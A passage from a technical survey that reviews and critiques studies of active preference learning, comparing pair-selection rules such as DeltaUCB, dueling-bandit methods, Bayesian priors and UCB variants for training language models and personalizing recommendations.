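Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used the same kind of ensemble to compare nine ways of choosing responses. Their main test uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of training comparisons. They process the prompts in batches of 64, and each batch goes through five steps.

1. Thirty openly available language models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
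2. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts the reward of each response. The average prediction is the estimate, and β times the standard deviation is the margin on either side of it.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A judge model, Qwen 3 235B, scores both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one.
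5. The ensemble trains on the comparisons collected so far.

No people judged the responses. When Melikidze and colleagues checked the judge, it agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels on 76.7% of pairs and with human choices on 62.7% of pairs in another collection.

Four of the nine rules don't use the ensemble. One of them chooses responses at random. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. It needs no judge because it treats the larger model's response as the winner.

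Three rules come from dueling bandits: Double Thompson Sampling, MaxMinLCB, and Saha's rule under the name InfoMax. The remaining two are new. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. It maximizes

(estimate + margin of one response) − (estimate − margin of the other).

Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Both new rules build on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, the difference in quality between the two responses matters more for training than how good each one is.

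Melikidze and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on each set of comparisons, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They tested the DPO version on math problems, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model assesses the answers. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for telling good responses from bad ones. The table shows the judge's average scores for the selected responses and the gains over the untrained model, which scored 0.506 and 0.290.

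| Selection rule | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
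| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 after DPO or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By this standard, all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random choice after DPO. On RewardBench 2, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse, while InfoMax's lead of 0.019 was just below the threshold.

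These thresholds are lenient, given how much scores vary between runs. In five repeats of DeltaUCB, the standard deviation was 0.006 after DPO and 0.011 on RewardBench 2, so two runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.008 after DPO about a third of the time, and by more than 0.02 on RewardBench 2 about a fifth of the time. Results from three other prompt collections, with up to 272,000 prompts, are more convincing than any single gap. After DPO, the three dueling-bandit rules scored below random choice in every collection. On RewardBench 2, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB also scored below random choice in every collection, though in one case by only 0.004.

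AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of DeltaUCB's gain after DPO. Without it, the mean gain is 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random choice and between 0.013 and 0.019 for the dueling-bandit rules, so the methods rank in the same order.

### Why two strong responses teach a model little

Suppose the ensemble has assessed four responses to a prompt. Their estimated rewards are 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.8 ± 0.3 for B, 0.2 ± 0.4 for C, and 1.0 ± 0.9 for D. The Bradley-Terry model turns these values into the chance that one response beats another.

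| Comparison | Estimated chance | Lowest plausible chance | Highest plausible chance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A over C | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| A over D | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| B over C | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| B over D | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| D over C | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

MaxMinLCB compares A with B because A has the best worst case of the four responses, 0.43 against B. InfoMax compares C with D, the pair with the widest range. DeltaUCB compares A with C, which has the highest plausible chance, 0.92. Double reversed Thompson sampling would also pick A and C about 74% of the time. Double Thompson Sampling, as tested here, would pick A and B about 98% of the time.

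Comparing A with B makes sense for finding the best response, but it has drawbacks for training. The label is unreliable, because even if the estimates are exact, A beats B only 55% of the time, compared with 86% for A against C. DPO also receives only the winner, not the margin, so it pushes the model away from B as strongly as it would from C, although B is nearly as good as A. Finally, two excellent responses may differ only in wording that doesn't help with other prompts.

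The selected data fit this explanation. MaxMinLCB's rejected responses scored only 0.18 below its chosen ones on the judge's scale, while DeltaUCB's scored 2.59 below. InfoMax instead often compared two responses from small, erratic models. The ensemble is most uncertain about these models, since large, recent ones almost always score well. The model trained on these comparisons then learned to prefer one mediocre response to another.

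A further test used the same selection rule with different pools of responses. Double reversed Thompson sampling produced a mean gain of 0.112 after DPO with all 30 models in the pool. The gain fell to 0.017 with only the 15 largest models, about the same as for the dueling-bandit rules, and was 0.090 with the five largest and the five smallest. A rule that selects for large gaps thus loses most of its benefit when the pool contains few weak responses.

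This is consistent with the earlier finding that close comparisons give the most information about the exact difference between two items. A language model in training has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones in general, and it can learn this even from answers the ensemble could have predicted.

The three dueling-bandit baselines are simplified versions of the published algorithms. In the example, Saha's original rule would first exclude C, because its highest plausible value, 0.6, is below A's lowest, 1.8. It would then compare B with D. InfoMax, the version tested here, omits the exclusion step, which helps explain why it chose so many poor responses. The tested version of Double Thompson Sampling draws a reward for each response uniformly from the range between its bounds, and draws again until it has two different responses. Unlike Wu and Liu's algorithm, it doesn't first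 exclude responses by their upper bounds. The results show that these simplified versions are poor ways to gather training data, but they aren't evidence that the original algorithms fail at finding the best response.

### How far DeltaUCB's lead extends

DeltaUCB belongs to the UCB family because it picks the pair of responses with the highest upper confidence bound, though the bound is on the gap between the two responses instead of the quality of one. It is unclear how much the optimism contributes. Setting β to 0 would turn DeltaUCB into a greedy rule that pairs the highest estimate with the lowest, which would also pick A and C in the example. Melikidze and colleagues tested only β values of 1 and 2.

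The repeats also gave lower results than the main test. DeltaUCB's average gain over five runs was +0.101 after DPO and +0.282 on RewardBench 2. The DPO gain is still more than twice that of random choice, but the RewardBench 2 gain is no longer distinguishable from random choice's. Tuning may explain part of the drop. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and picked the best by its results on the same benchmarks, which favors lucky runs. Random choice had no settings to tune. The dueling-bandit rules had the same advantage as DeltaUCB, so tuning can't explain their poor results.

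The ensemble also benefited from earlier data, because its features come from a strong reward model already trained on other comparisons. Random choice doesn't use that data. This advantage is fair for someone who has a good reward model, but the results may not carry over to a language or specialist field where nobody has built one.

For DPO alone, DeltaQwen is a strong baseline. It had a higher mean gain than DeltaUCB in all four prompt collections and used no judgments. However, its reward models were poor, with gains of 0.085 to 0.153 on RewardBench 2.

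Two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO, change the order again. Both also train the language model directly on comparisons, but with different formulas.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
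| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Under IPO, Double Thompson Sampling, DeltaUCB and random choice perform about equally well, given a standard deviation of about 0.011 between runs. Under SimPO, the difference between DeltaUCB and random choice is within noise. So with all 60,000 comparisons, DeltaUCB has a large advantage over random choice only under DPO. But some differences under IPO appear when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded. The mean gain is then 0.057 for DeltaUCB, 0.027 for random choice and 0.012 for Double Thompson Sampling. MaxMinLCB hardly improved the model under any of the three methods, and InfoMax under IPO ruined the model, whose score on math problems fell from 0.758 to 0.001.

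The advantage that remains under all three methods is that the new rules need fewer comparisons. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either new rule gave better results than 60,000 chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by a dueling-bandit rule. DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling also reached their best results early under IPO and SimPO. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the complete original dataset.

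DeltaUCB may not save computation even when it saves labels. It needs 30 responses to each prompt before it can pick two. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating these responses for the whole collection took 600 hours of processor time, and judging them all took another 600. At those rates, generating and judging two random responses for every prompt takes about 80 hours. Choosing 10,000 pairs with DeltaUCB takes about 110 hours, nearly all of it spent generating responses that are never compared. The method is therefore useful mainly when people supply the judgments, which they did not do in this experiment.

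### Asking about near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, recommend almost the opposite of DeltaUCB. In their problem each prompt comes with exactly two responses, and the system chooses which prompts to send to annotators. The goal is to predict the winner of every pair with as few labels as possible. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

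margin − |estimated difference|,

which is how far the interval would have to shrink before the winner is clear.

If a pair's margin is the sum of its two responses' margins, this rule gives D against C in the earlier example a score of 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, the highest of the six pairs. A against B gets 0.3. A against C, the comparison DeltaUCB would choose, scores lowest, at −1.2, because its winner is already clear.

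Zhao and Jun use an example with d unrelated pairs to show how many fewer labels their rule can need. The two options differ in value by 1 in every pair except one, where they differ by a small number ε. A rule that always asks about the pair with the widest confidence interval keeps returning to every pair until it has settled the hardest one, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

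The words "nearly optimal" refer to a second, more complicated algorithm with a guarantee that depends on how close the pairs are. This guarantee has little practical use because the algorithm starts with a fixed-length warm-up, which alone takes more than two million labels with 10 features, 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of error. Zhao and Jun ran their experiments with the greedy rule.

Zhao and Jun used three public collections of comparisons (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback). They requested labels in batches of 50 and ran each method 50 times. The five baselines were random choice, the smallest estimated difference, the widest interval, D-optimal design, and a rule that goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower bound is below a threshold. The greedy rule predicted winners more accurately than all five on the Anthropic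 and UltraFeedback data. On Nectar it led early, but choosing the smallest estimated difference caught up later. They present these results only as curves.

The baselines are well chosen because the greedy rule combines two of them. D-optimal design, which uses only uncertainty, did well early but improved little later. Choosing the smallest estimated difference, which ignores uncertainty, improved slowly at first but did well by the end. The comparison included no dueling-bandit algorithm designed for low regret.

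### Bayesian preference inference

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tests a method related to Double Thompson Sampling, with a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation. The method trains one reward model and then applies the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the best-fitting ones. The curvature of the training loss at the best-fitting weights gives the spread. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have determined that weight well, so its spread is small.

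The calculation is feasible because it covers only the last layer's 512 or so weights, which give a matrix of about 260,000 entries. But training also adjusted other layers, about 6 million weights in all. The method treats nearly all of these weights as known exactly, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

To choose a pair, the system draws one plausible set of rewards and takes the response that scores best under it. It then chooses a second response according to a setting, α. At α = 1 it favors strong responses, at α = 0 it favors the one whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, and values in between mix the two. The only baseline chose pairs at random. All responses came from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another model, PairRM, replaced the annotators.

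After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained on random pairs predicted PairRM's choice in 56.1% of test cases. The new method scored highest with α = 0.5, at 59.7%. Both figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. All five values of α did better than random pairs, but the differences between them are too small to show which is best.

With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 54.9% for random pairs and 63.5% for α = 1. Cercola and colleagues describe this as a 14% improvement, but the difference is 8.6 percentage points, or about 16% of the baseline. The difference also comes from a single run. The baseline scored lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that chance moves these results by a point or more. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and all of these reward models are close to the 50% expected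 from guessing.

### Where the studies disagree

Zhao and Jun find close comparisons the most useful, while Melikidze and colleagues get their best results from lopsided ones. Their different goals explain much of this disagreement. Zhao and Jun count how many winners a reward model predicts correctly, and the close pairs are the ones it gets wrong. DPO needs examples of what to do and what to avoid, and never has to predict a winner. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

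Different goals can't fully explain the studies' different results, because all three also trained reward models. A version of Double Thompson Sampling produced worse reward models than random choice in Melikidze and colleagues' test, while a related rule produced better ones in Cercola and colleagues' test.

A likely reason is that the systems had different options to choose from. Picking two of 30 responses determines which kinds of response the reward model is trained on. A rule that keeps the two strongest leaves out poor responses, which RewardBench 2 tests whether the reward model can recognize. In Zhao and Jun's problem, the pairs are fixed, and the test pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs. Their rule changes how often each kind of pair appears, but it can't pair two excellent responses with each other. Cercola and colleagues' responses all came from one small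 model, so even the strongest candidates were probably far from perfect.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither Melikidze and colleagues nor Zhao and Jun tested the other's rule. Running the near-tie rule on the pool of 30 responses would test the explanation directly. In the four-response example, the near-tie rule picks the same pair as InfoMax, so it might do fairly well on RewardBench 2 and badly after DPO.

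### K-Sort Arena

Public leaderboards use comparisons to rank models rather than to train them. Visitors enter a prompt, see outputs from anonymous models and vote. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a leaderboard for image and video generators that uses a UCB formula to choose which models to compare. Visitors see four outputs at once, which is practical because people take in images much faster than text.

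The system describes each generator's ability by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives it a cautious score S = μ − 3σ. In each round, it starts with the generator that has taken part in the fewest comparisons. It then adds the three opponents with the highest values of

|difference in S| + α √(ln n / number of past meetings),

where n is the number of comparisons so far.

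As printed, the formula favors opponents with very different scores, although Li and colleagues say its first term favors opponents of similar strength, on the grounds that a match between the best and the worst generator reveals little. If the first generator has a score of 30 and has met two possible opponents, with scores of 29 and 10, equally often, the formula picks the one with 10. DeltaUCB also favors large gaps, but the aim here is to rank the generators, and the order of those with similar scores is the hardest to establish.

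A deeper problem with the regret argument is that UCB's standard guarantee does not apply. Li and colleagues claim to prove that their method is better than random matching, treating each pair of generators as an arm and the information gained about the ranking as the reward. The guarantee requires each arm to have a fixed average reward that the algorithm observes. But the tenth comparison of two generators adds less information than the first, and a vote shows only which generator won, not how much the ranking improved. A leaderboard's users also care about its accuracy, not the total reward collected. The case for the matching rule therefore depends on simulations.

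In these simulations, K-Sort Arena ranked 50 imaginary generators correctly after 716 rounds, compared with 11,692 for random pairs with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The claim that K-Sort Arena is 16.3 times as efficient comes from this comparison. But the two systems differ in the number of outputs per round and the statistical model as well as in the matching rule. K-Sort Arena required viewing 2,864 outputs and the Elo system 23,384, a factor of about 8. With two outputs per round, K-Sort Arena needed about 1,500 rounds, or 3,000 outputs, so showing four at once roughly halved the number of rounds but barely reduced the number of outputs viewed.

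One test varied only the matching rule, with four outputs per round. Random matching had not produced a stable ranking after 3,000 rounds, matching by similar strength also failed to produce one, and the UCB formula converged fastest. This supports the formula, though most of the benefit may come from its second term. Fifty generators form 1,225 pairs, and 716 rounds of four give each pair an average of only 3.5 meetings, so a rule that spreads meetings evenly would help by itself.

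The simulations also lack a strong baseline. In the test with about 1,500 rounds of two outputs, the better generator always won, so merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, could have ranked the generators with at most 237 comparisons. Merge sort would be less reliable with real voters, who disagree most about generators of nearly equal quality. But the simulations don't reproduce that pattern either, because their noisy version reverses 5% of results, however close the generators are in quality. Li and colleagues also collected more than 1,000 votes from professors and graduate students, but they used them to produce a leaderboard and didn't compare matching rules.

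## From 2025: learning one person's preferences in a few questions

A company can buy tens of thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, but a person who wants a dinner suggestion may answer only ten. With so few answers, a UCB rule that starts with no data can base few of its choices on earlier answers. UCB1 may run out of questions before it has shown each item once. For Relative UCB, 20 items form 190 pairs, so after ten questions at least 180 pairs still have their starting bound. Both rules use the session to try options they have no data on, which makes sense only if many more questions will follow.

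Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make up for having few answers from one person by using information from other people, information about similar items, or stronger assumptions about the answers. If such a method beats UCB, the reason may be the extra information or that it chooses better questions.

### Eight series and six questions

An invented example illustrates how the two differ. A system can show a reader six comic strips from eight series, and the reader says whether they like each one. Earlier readers fell into two equally common types.

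| Series | Office fans like | Politics fans like |
|---|---|---|
| Two office series | 80% of strips | 20% of strips |
| Two political series | 20% of strips | 80% of strips |
| Four other series | 50% of strips | 50% of strips |

UCB1 runs out of questions after showing one strip from each of six series, so it has no answers about the other two. On average the reader has liked three of the six strips, and UCB1 has no way to choose among those three series.

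A method that knows the two types can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type after every answer. If the reader likes one office strip, the probability that they are an office fan rises from 50% to 80%. If they like a second, it rises to 94%. The first answer also changes the forecasts for series the reader has not seen. The chance of liking a strip from the other office series rises from 50% to 68%, and the chance of liking a political strip falls from 50% to 32%.

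The table gives the share of strips the reader would like in the series the system finally recommends, averaged over all possible answers. UCB1 shows the series in random order and breaks ties at random.

| Who chooses the questions | How the system uses the answers | Liked strips in the recommended series |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Prior only | 50% |
| UCB1 | Each series separately | 60% |
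| UCB1 | With the prior | 73% |
| Information gain | With the prior | 77% |
| UCB with the prior | With the prior | 77% |

The method with information gain beats UCB1 by 17 points. The prior accounts for 13 of these, since UCB1's questions yield 73% when the system uses the prior to interpret the answers. The other 4 come from choosing better questions. UCB1 spends two to four of its questions on the series that both types like equally, and the answers to those questions reveal nothing about the type.

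UCB does as well as information gain if it has the same prior. The prior leaves no uncertainty about the four other series, so UCB gives them no bonus. At least one office or political series always has an expected share of 50% or more, plus a bonus, so UCB never asks about the other four. Information gain would do better if the most revealing series were one that neither type would want the system to recommend.

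The prior can also be misleading. For a reader who likes 90% of strips from one of the four other series and 10% of everything else, UCB1 recommends the right series in just over half of sessions. A method that assumes every reader fits one of the two types never queries that series.

### Pep: a prior learned from other people

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an assistant that must learn how a new user wants a question answered. For example, two people may ask what to do about a headache, one who is pregnant and must avoid ibuprofen, and another who has a race tomorrow and wants to take it. Such a task involves 20 to 30 criteria, including safety, urgency, tone and level of detail, but each person cares about only two to four of them.

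Their method, Pep, first uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about five criteria, one at a time, and updates its estimate of the user's preferences by Bayes' rule after each answer. At the end it predicts the whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about. One version of Pep sorts people into types, as in the comics example. The version in the main experiments uses linear regression with about 10,000 parameters. It picks the next criterion by information gain or by choosing the one whose answer is most uncertain, whichever did better on validation data.

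All the users were simulated. The test covered medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning, with 100 problems in each domain and 50 users per problem. Pep learned from 80% of the problems and was tested on the other 20%. GPT-4.1 wrote each final answer from the predicted profile and also judged how well the answer suited the user. In the table, 0 is the score for an answer written without knowledge of the user, and 100 is the score for one written from the user's full profile.

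| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasize Pep's lead over reinforcement learning, 80.8 to 68.5 on average. But a baseline that asks no questions and assumes everyone has average preferences scores 75.5, and it beats reinforcement learning in three of the four domains. Pep, which asks five questions, scores about 5 points higher than this baseline.

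In a further test, little of this gain came from choosing the questions well. After five questions, Pep had closed 24% of the gap between the average user's preferences and the person's true ones, compared with 21% when the same model used random questions. If those shares hold for the average scores above, choosing questions adaptively adds less than 1 point out of 100. Six random questions do as well as five chosen ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences from the model, extra questions helped very little, because each answer then revealed only one preference.

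They also measure how often two users who give different answers get different follow-up questions. Pep changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases, while the reinforcement-learning model did so in at most 28%, and never on the mathematical problems. Changing the question does not by itself make the answers good. CollabLLM, a model trained for interactive conversation, changed its next question in 75% of cases in the social domain, but its answers scored only 24.8 there.

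The comparison didn't include a bandit algorithm. Plain UCB would have been a weak baseline because it lacks the profiles that give Pep most of its advantage. A fair version would use Pep's model and ask about the criterion that could plausibly matter most to the user. The reinforcement-learning model isn't a substitute for this baseline. It learned from the same profiles, but only through a single score at the end of each conversation, so its lower result mainly shows the value of learning from each preference directly.

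### Borrowing answers from similar pairs

A system can also learn more from a few answers by applying them to similar items. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, AAAI 2026) adds this technique to Relative UCB and Double Thompson Sampling. If a reader prefers one office strip to a political strip, the method also counts that answer as partial evidence about other office and political strips.

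Each borrowed answer has a weight between 0 and 1 for how closely the two pairs are related. Let n be the number of answers that bear on a pair, direct and borrowed, and let W be the sum of their weights, with 1 for each direct answer. The margin around the estimated win rate is then

√(α n ln t) / W.

Without borrowed answers, W equals n and this is Relative UCB's usual margin. If a pair has been compared directly four times, a fifth direct comparison would shrink the margin by 11%. A borrowed answer with a weight of 0.9 would shrink it by 9%, but one with a weight of 0.2 would widen it by 6%. Here a borrowed answer shrinks the margin only if its weight is above 0.47, and this threshold stays between 0.41 and 0.5 however often the pair has been compared. Borrowing from loosely related pairs therefore gives a wider margin than ignoring them.

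The weights come from features of the items and from extra judgments by the user or a language model about which pairs are related. These judgments can be wrong, but direct answers gradually outweigh them.

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on recorded rankings of ten kinds of sushi and ten cars, on a standard optimization problem with several conflicting objectives, and on responses by language models. They compared them with the original Relative UCB and Double Thompson Sampling, and with three algorithms that assume a Bradley-Terry model with features, including Saha's rule. The paper reports the results only as plots of regret. On sushi and cars, both original algorithms beat the three that use features, and the versions with borrowed answers did even better.

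Every user was simulated, and most of the sessions were long. The sushi and car sessions ran for 2,000 rounds, which could cover each of the 45 pairs formed by ten items 44 times. The optimization problem had many more candidates and 200 rounds, and the two original algorithms did poorly on it. Relative UCB with borrowed answers beat Double Thompson Sampling with borrowed answers there, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that deterministic rules may cope better with scarce feedback.

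Each new algorithm selects pairs by the same rule as the original, so its lead comes from the features or the extra judgments, which the original algorithms did not have. The results suggest that Relative UCB does badly with few answers because it treats every pair as unrelated, and that its rule for choosing pairs works well enough with more information.

The theory supports this less than the plots do. If the items fall into C groups, the regret bound for the new version of Relative UCB grows as K̂² ln T divided by the smallest weight, where K̂ is the larger of C and the size of the largest group. K̂² is always at least K, the number of items, because there are at most K̂ groups with at most K̂ items each. With 100 items in ten groups of ten, for example, K̂² is 100. Zoghi and colleagues had already proved a bound of order K ln T for Relative UCB without using any information about similarity.

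### UserAlign: treating every answer as certain

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, use UserAlign to pick the response a person likes best from a pool a model has already generated, such as 20 dinner suggestions or 40 images. UserAlign needs no data from other people. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, where each response's score is a weighted sum of features from existing text and image models.

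UserAlign keeps a confidence region, the set of feature weights that are plausible given the answers so far. In each round, it takes the response with the highest estimated value as the leader. The challenger is the response that could beat the leader by the most under any weights in the region. The method stops when no response could beat the leader by more than a threshold ε. This is an optimistic rule of the UCB family, closely related to LUCB and POP-BO.

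The theory defines this region by a tolerance on the log-likelihood, as in POP-BO, and the proven tolerance is again far too large for a short session. For 64 features and ten answers, the tolerance is about 690, but the log-likelihoods of any two permitted sets of weights can differ by at most 30. Even after 199 answers, the tolerance is about 1,060 and the largest possible difference is 597. The answers therefore exclude no permitted weights, and the rule keeps pairing the leader with the response whose features differ most from the leader's.

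UserAlign therefore treats every answer as error-free. If the person prefers A to B, it removes all weights under which B would be worth more than A. The table shows how often simulated users preferred the final response to the model's default response under this version, the version that uses only the proven region, and random pairs.

| Task | UserAlign | Comparisons used | Random pairs, about as many comparisons | Proven region, 199 comparisons |
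|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 98.7% | 19.1 | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| Travel | 100% | 20.7 | 85.3% | 76.7% |
| Images | 94.7% | 49.3 | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| General questions | 96.3% | 21.1 | 81.6% | 72.5% |

With the proven region, the optimistic rule did worse after 199 comparisons than random pairs did after 20 or 50. The same rule with a smaller region beat random pairs on every task. All three methods used the same features and fit the same model to the answers, so the differences in their results come entirely from the choice of questions. Taking a UCB rule's confidence bounds straight from a theorem can therefore make the rule look worse than random choice. Pădurean and colleagues ran no other dueling-bandit algorithm. They also did not report results for the proven region with a tolerance tuned for short sessions, which Xu and colleagues had used for POP-BO.

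The comparison also omits a simple knockout, in which the winner of each comparison is matched against a new response. If answers contain no errors, a knockout finds the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39. With ε = 0, UserAlign used slightly more than that on the text tasks and 10 more on images. A looser threshold requires fewer comparisons. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign stopped after about 11 on food and 12 on travel, and users still preferred its response 100% and 94.7% of the time, respectively. The features are more clearly useful in a large pool. With 1,000 food suggestions, UserAlign reached 90.7% after 10 comparisons, while random pairs reached 76.0%. A knockout would have covered only 11 suggestions by then.

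Most of the simulated users were a language model set to answer as consistently as possible, which suits the method. Real people make mistakes, and a single wrong answer permanently removes the person's true weights from the region. Someone who answers wrongly one time in ten will get all ten answers right in only 35% of sessions. The damage is limited because UserAlign makes its final estimate with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which allows for errors, but a mistake can still lead it to ask the wrong questions afterwards.

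Pădurean and colleagues tested this with 960 participants on Mechanical Turk. Half played a character described on the screen, and the others followed their own taste. Each participant made 10 comparisons of food suggestions or 20 of images, then compared the final choice with the model's default.

| Task | Preferences | Random response | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Character's | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
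| Food | Own | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | Character's | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images | Own | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

UserAlign beats random pairs by an average of 7.9 points across the four rows, with a standard error of 2.4, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance. It is less certain for people who followed their own taste, where the lead is 6.2 points with a 95% margin of error of 7.0. Randomly chosen comparisons account for most of the improvement over a random response, more than 30 points in every row.

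### Letting people say how sure they are

Another way to deal with errors is to ask people how confident they are. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Xbox controller vibrations that differed in intensity, rhythm, sharpness and the balance between two motors. Participants felt two vibrations, chose one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The system modeled preferences with a Gaussian process and picked each pair by information gain.

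The confidence rating sets how much noise the model assumes in an answer. If one vibration is worth one unit more than the other, and we leave out a small constant, the modeled probability that the person chooses the better one is 54% at a confidence of 1, 72% at 3 and 94% at 4. At 5, the model assumes practically no errors, which is UserAlign's assumption. An unsure answer therefore hardly changes the model, while a sure one is treated as almost certainly correct. The person's confidence isn't available before they answer, so the system uses a fixed noise level to choose the next pair.

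Thirteen people made 40 comparisons each, which took just under 13 minutes on average. The model then correctly predicted 48 of their 52 choices (92.3%) in a validation round. This test was fairly easy because, of the four pairs each person judged, one set the predicted best vibration against the predicted worst and another repeated an earlier pair in reverse order. Participants also adjusted the four settings by hand to make their ideal vibration, which the model ranked above 81% of all possible vibrations on average. Random settings would average 50%, and a model that had found each person's favorite would come close to 100%, so the model had learned people's general tastes better than their exact favorites.

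The study with people had no competing algorithm, so it can't show whether information gain did better than UCB or random pairs. It also can't show whether the confidence ratings improved the predictions. Participants may also have agreed on much of what they liked, in which case a model of the average person would have predicted many of the choices. Researchers could test the effects of the ratings and of shared tastes without recruiting anyone, by refitting the recorded answers first without the ratings and then with the other participants' answers in place of the person's own.

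On an artificial landscape with several peaks, Zhang and colleagues compared information gain with EUBO, a rule that picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. EUBO concentrated its questions around one peak, while information gain spread its questions more widely. They recommend information gain when the system may later have to choose under new limits, such as a cap on intensity, and suggest that a session could start with information gain and then switch to EUBO. They assume that preferences stay fixed throughout, although a hand can get used to vibration within a few minutes.

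### A new method that adopts UCB

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) uses UCB as the selection rule in its own method. The user might be a planner who wants delivery routes that balance distance, fuel, time and the driver's familiarity with the roads. The planner can't easily put weights on these objectives but can say which of two routes looks better. Once the system has learned the weights, a solver computes the best route for any new set of stops.

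The system prepares 10,000 random candidate solutions in advance and sorts them into clusters of similar ones. It trains an ensemble of 25 sets of weights, whose predictions for each candidate have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For question t, it picks two clusters at random and shows the candidate from each with the highest value of

(1 − 1/t) μ + (1/t) σ.

At the first question, the formula depends only on uncertainty. Dividing it by 1 − 1/t gives an exploration constant of 1/(t − 1). This constant is 1 at the second question, 0.1 at the eleventh and 0.02 at the fifty-first, so the rule is almost greedy after ten questions.

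That suits the planner, who needs a good route, so the system has to weigh the objectives correctly for good routes and can ignore how the planner would rank terrible ones. In a test where users configured a computer, choosing by σ alone, as is common in active learning, left the final solution 8.0% worse than the best possible. Choosing by μ alone reduced the gap to 2.7%, and the UCB formula reduced it to 2.2%, each with a standard error of 0.2. Most of the benefit comes from asking about good candidates, and the uncertainty bonus adds little. The clusters matter more. Without them, 98.3% of pairs on the routing task came from the same cluster, and the final routes were 13.5% worse than the best possible, compared with 0.5% with clusters.

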